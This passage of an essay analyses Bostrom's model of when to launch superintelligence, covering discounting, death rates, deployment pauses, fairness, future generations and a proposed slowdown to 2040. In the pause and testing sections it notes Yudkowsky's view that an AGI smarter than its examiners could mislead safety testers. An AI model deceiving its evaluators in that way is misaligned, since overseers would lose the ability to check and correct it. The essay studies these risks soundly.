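With a 3% discount rate, people care a little less about each year of life the further away it is, so a year about 23 years from now counts half as much as this one. The 1,400-year life is then worth about 33 present years and the 40-year life about 18, which makes the longer life worth less than twice as much as the one people already have, instead of 35 times as much.

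Better lives make people more impatient. If life after a successful launch is twice as good, every year of delay costs more.

Finally, Bostrom allows for people's caution. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. He therefore assumes that the value of a life is proportional to its length to the power of 0.74, a figure based on studies in health economics. Doubling a life's length then makes it only 67% more valuable. These studies provide little evidence of how people would value their thousandth year.

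The table shows the effect of adding these assumptions in turn, for a risk that falls by a tenth each year. The waiting times are from the paper, and the last column is calculated from its formulas.

| Assumptions | Best wait at 20% risk | Best wait at 50% risk | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 97% |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 44% |
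| Also, life becomes twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 72% |
| Also, people are cautious | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 61% |

The 97% is therefore less reliable than the paper's waiting times. A modest preference for the near future cuts the 97% by more than half, while the recommended wait at a 50% risk stays between about seven and 11 years in all four versions.

### How fast people die

Bostrom bases all these waiting times on an assumption that overstates the harm of delay. To keep the mathematics simple, he converts an average of 40 remaining years into a constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year. With eight billion people, that would mean 200 million deaths in the first year. But his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the population.

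The two figures differ because most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. A constant rate spreads their deaths evenly over time, which puts far too many in the next few years. The constant rate becomes more accurate for very long delays, because real death rates rise steeply as people age.

The error matters, however, because the paper recommends short delays. If we put 0.8% into the formula instead of 2.5%, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth a year rises from eight months to nearly 11 years. The true wait would be a little shorter, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they get older. But someone who accepts everything else in the simplest timing model should still want to wait years rather than months.

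### A short pause at the end

In a more detailed model, Bostrom separates the time before AGI exists from any pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go much faster during the pause, because researchers could then examine the system itself, test it in confinement and perhaps use it to help with their work. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months, 25% a year for the next year, and much more slowly after that. By the end of the first two periods, the risk has fallen by roughly half.

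The best pause in Bostrom's model is usually short. If AGI were available now with a 20% risk, the best pause would be 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and pause before they deploy it. If AGI were 20 years away by default and a decision-maker could speed it up without limit, the best choice in the model would be to build it at once and then pause for 1.3 years. But this result depends on the model's high death rate, at which 39% of people would die during those 20 years, more than twice the share that ordinary death rates suggest.

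Bostrom's calculation also depends on whether people can safely study a finished AGI. He treats the period when they have one to study as the best time for safety work. Yudkowsky thinks a system smarter than its examiners could mislead them. If Yudkowsky is right, research in that period might produce only false confidence, and the period would also be the most dangerous.

Another difficulty is who would carry out the pause. Bostrom likes the idea of the leading company using its lead to take extra precautions, since this needs no new regulations and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he also says that whichever company leads is only a few months ahead. That is shorter than the 1.3-year pause that is optimal in his model, so several companies would have to pause together, which would probably require a government or a treaty.

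Bostrom also models tests that reveal how dangerous a system is. The decision-maker doesn't know whether the risk starts at 1%, 99% or one of five levels in between. A system with a risk of 20% passes each test 80% of the time, so one pass is weak evidence of safety, but repeated failures are a clear warning. The best plan is to launch early if the tests go well and wait if they go badly. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it brings the launch forward by two years and slightly raises the risk. This model also assumes that the AI cannot fool its examiners.

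### Who bears the risk

The best launch date for a person depends on their age and health. An 85-year-old woman might have a 10% chance of dying within a year, and a 20-year-old man a 0.07% chance. If the risk of dying from AGI is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year raises the chance of surviving the launch from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of 2.5%. That gain is far too small to justify her 10% risk of dying while she waits, whereas he should wait more than two decades. No launch date suits them both, and averaging over the whole population hides this conflict.

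Bostrom thinks fairness favours going faster. Many people hold that we should give extra weight to helping those who are worst off, and the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. This argument is persuasive about the sick but less convincing about the poor, because they might also be the last to receive any new treatment. If only a tenth of people got the 1,400-year lives, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years. The highest acceptable risk by Bostrom's simplest test would still be 77%, even though nine people in ten would gain nothing from risking their lives.

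Two very different plans can also produce the same average. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that a 97% chance of killing everyone has the same effect on average life expectancy as killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call the second plan monstrous, but the first is arguably worse, since the survivors of the second could have children. Bostrom answered that killing a random group of people may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, even if the numbers are the same. That distinction is reasonable, but it is weaker for the people who build the machine, because they would be doing more than allowing something to happen.

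The comparison with surgery has a similar weakness, because patients decide about their own operations. Jan Kulveit, who wrote about the spread of successionism, objected that Bostrom replaces the patient with a planner who decides for everybody. Bostrom replied that studying the trade-offs can inform a choice without saying who should make it. This is true, but it means that even a correct calculation would not answer de Garis's Terrans, who refuse to let anyone else risk their lives.

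### Whether people would get such long lives, and want them

Bostrom gets 1,400 years by assuming that a superintelligence that does not kill everyone will also cure their ageing. It might instead serve a small group, or the cure might be much harder than expected. Some readers also worried about outcomes worse than death, such as a few people using obedient AIs to hold complete power over everyone else. Bostrom's models include only good lives and death. Someone who thinks permanent servitude is a real possibility should accept much less risk than he calculates, because a long life in servitude would be worse than a short life.

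People also might not want to live for so long. Bostrom considers the view that years beyond about 70 add little to a life, so people should wait much longer to launch, since a launch could deprive the young of a full life while offering the old little. He rejects this view because he thinks people mistake the pains of old age for a reason not to live long. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of their remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

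The study shows that old people value their lives more than outsiders tend to assume, but someone who wants another year may not want another thousand. Most of Minsky's audiences thought lives were already long enough. They may well have been imagining centuries of frailty, and might answer differently if they could expect to stay young. However, the argument for taking a large risk depends on people wanting a longer life enough to risk losing the one they have, not just being willing to live longer if the chance arises.

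### Slower medicine and other ways to wait

A cure for ageing that did not need AGI would greatly weaken the case for hurrying. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. They could then postpone AGI for 50 years with no more added risk of dying in the meantime than waiting less than ten years would carry today.

Even partial progress against ageing would justify a longer wait. If the risk from building AGI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, halving the present death rate from 0.8% to 0.4% through better medicine would lengthen the best wait from nearly 11 years to 18. This supports the technoprogressive plan to spend more on ageing research while restraining AI.

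One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that Bostrom carefully models different rates of safety progress but never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is. The complaint is fair, because he admits that a breakthrough could postpone the best launch date considerably. In his replies, he says technical progress on longevity has been slow so far, but suggests that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. If so, that would be a reason to use such AI for medicine and wait before building anything more powerful.

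Other readers mentioned cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that someone can revive them later. If it worked, a person who died during a delay might still see the future. Bostrom thinks there is at least a somewhat decent chance that present methods preserve people well enough for revival, but hardly anyone signs up. How much people would lose from a delay therefore depends partly on whether they are willing to try alternatives such as cryonics.

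### The people who come later

Bostrom deliberately leaves people who do not exist yet out of his calculation. In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, he says of this person-affecting view, "I would not argue that this is the correct stance". He studies it as one part of a more complicated morality.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought that even this gave the view too much credit. He pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Suppose people in 1800 could have accepted a 90% risk of extinction in return for a 10% chance of living for 1,400 years. Under Bostrom's simplest model, they should have accepted, and most likely none of us would exist.

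Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on present citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now. Another participant in the discussion cited falling birth rates as evidence that most people care mainly about those already alive. But people can care less about future people and still care about them a good deal. Kulveit also observed that existing people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. Even a person-affecting view can take these wishes into account, though a calculation of life expectancy doesn't.

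A fairly small concern for future generations can delay the recommended launch by about ten years. A reader tested this by programming the simplest timing model and assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. If the risk of extinction starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, people who cared only about themselves would launch after eight months and expect to live for 1,120 years. Those willing to make the sacrifice would wait 11 years and expect to live for 1,008, and the risk at launch would be 6% instead of about 19%.

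On the total view, the calculation depends mostly on future people. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that delay loses an enormous amount of value, because stars are burning energy that could support a vast number of happy lives. But extinction would lose far more, because the future could last for billions of years. If it lasted for one billion, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to ten million years. Bostrom therefore advised people who hold the total view to put safety well ahead of speed. He also noted that people who count only existing lives have more reason to hurry, so the 2026 paper doesn't contradict the 2003 one.

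On the total view, people should not wait forever to build AGI, because humanity might destroy itself in some other way first. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, calculates that people should wait until the yearly proportional improvement from safety work is no larger than the yearly risk of another existential catastrophe. If that other risk is 0.1% a year, and the risk from AGI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, they should wait about 29 years, by which time the risk from AGI is below 1%.

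Binder also warns that selfish actors should be willing to take bigger gambles than humanity as a whole, so spreading safety techniques may not always make the world safer. For instance, a dictator who wants to live for centuries might refuse to launch an AI with a 99% chance of killing him. If researchers gave him a method that lowered that chance to 60%, he might launch it.

### Wealth and longer life

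Many people hope that AGI will make them rich as well as healthy. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones examines a related problem. A planner can use AI to speed up economic growth, but only by accepting the same risk of extinction each year it runs, and must decide when to stop. According to Bostrom, Jones finds that the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and that the planner should accept much more risk if AI also reduces death rates.

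A simple version of the problem shows why. Suppose AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year with a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and a year of life is now worth six times what a person consumes in a year. Both the growth and the risk end when the planner stops using AI. At first, a year of growth makes every later year of life about 1.7% more valuable, which outweighs the 1% risk of extinction. As people get richer, the gain shrinks until it no longer outweighs the risk.

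| Value of an extra pound when a person's consumption doubles | When to stop | Total risk of extinction by then |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to a half | After 40 years | 33% |
| Falls to a quarter | After about 4.5 years | 4% |
| Falls to an eighth | After about 2.4 years | 2% |

Economists have used all three of these assumptions, and the first allows about 14 times as much risk as the last. Someone who accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction for the sake of growth may do so mainly because of how they think rich people value money.

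Transhumanists have a much better argument for taking risks if they appeal to longer life rather than economic growth. On the assumption in the second row, even unlimited wealth would make a year of life only a sixth more valuable than it is now, so a single gamble on it would be worth at most a 14% risk of death. If AI instead doubled people's remaining years without making them richer, the limit would be 50% for someone who values all those years equally. The limits differ because a rich person soon runs out of useful things to buy but can still enjoy another year of life.

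### Delay until 2040

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström describes Bostrom as mostly in favour of rushing and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58, writes that an AI catastrophe might prevent him from reaching 65. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises Bostrom's paper in *Import AI 445* (2026) under a heading that says superintelligence could save and extend lives, "so we should go for it". Kulveit had predicted that people would quote the paper as a vague argument for speed despite its caveats. Bostrom himself states that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

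The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to go much more slowly. The group's 2026 plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look*. The group does not think people can prevent superintelligence altogether. It recommends a "verified slowdown" agreed by the United States and China, under which several companies in several countries would develop AI gradually and openly. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors and a former OpenAI researcher, says companies should disclose everything except the numbers that make up the trained model, so that outsiders can check their work.

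Bostrom's method can test whether this would be good for people now alive. Suppose superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030 with a 20% risk of killing everyone. At present death rates, about 8% of people would die during a ten-year delay. To make up for those deaths, the delay would have to reduce the risk to about 13% or less. That seems a realistic aim for ten years of serious work, though success isn't guaranteed.

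With Bostrom's death rate of 2.5%, however, about 22% of people would die in those ten years, and the delay would be a mistake even if it made superintelligence perfectly safe. The delay is much easier to justify on the total view. If the risk of some other existential catastrophe is 0.1% a year, the delay only has to raise the chance of a good outcome from 80% to a little under 81%.

All of this assumes the slowdown works as planned. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early, seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again later. It might drive the work into secret or military projects, or to less cooperative countries. Chips and methods might also keep improving during the pause, so that AI would advance in a dangerous leap when it ended. Limits on chips would reduce that danger but revive More's worry about an authoritarian state.

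The plan is closer to Bostrom's advice than the date suggests. Thomas Larsen, another of its authors, told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". If most of that decade came when AI was already close to superintelligence, researchers could study the kind of system Bostrom thinks they could learn most from. If it came earlier, they would study weaker systems and might learn less.

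A fixed date is simple to write into a treaty, but a date such as 2040 could be too early if safety research fails, or needlessly late if it succeeds by 2034. Bostrom's model of testing suggests that an agreement should instead depend on evidence about the systems. But decision-makers could easily use such a rule to keep delaying. Bostrom points out that if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may prefer to wait a few decades, and their successors may then make the same choice, in which case the old and the sick would never get the chance to benefit from AGI.
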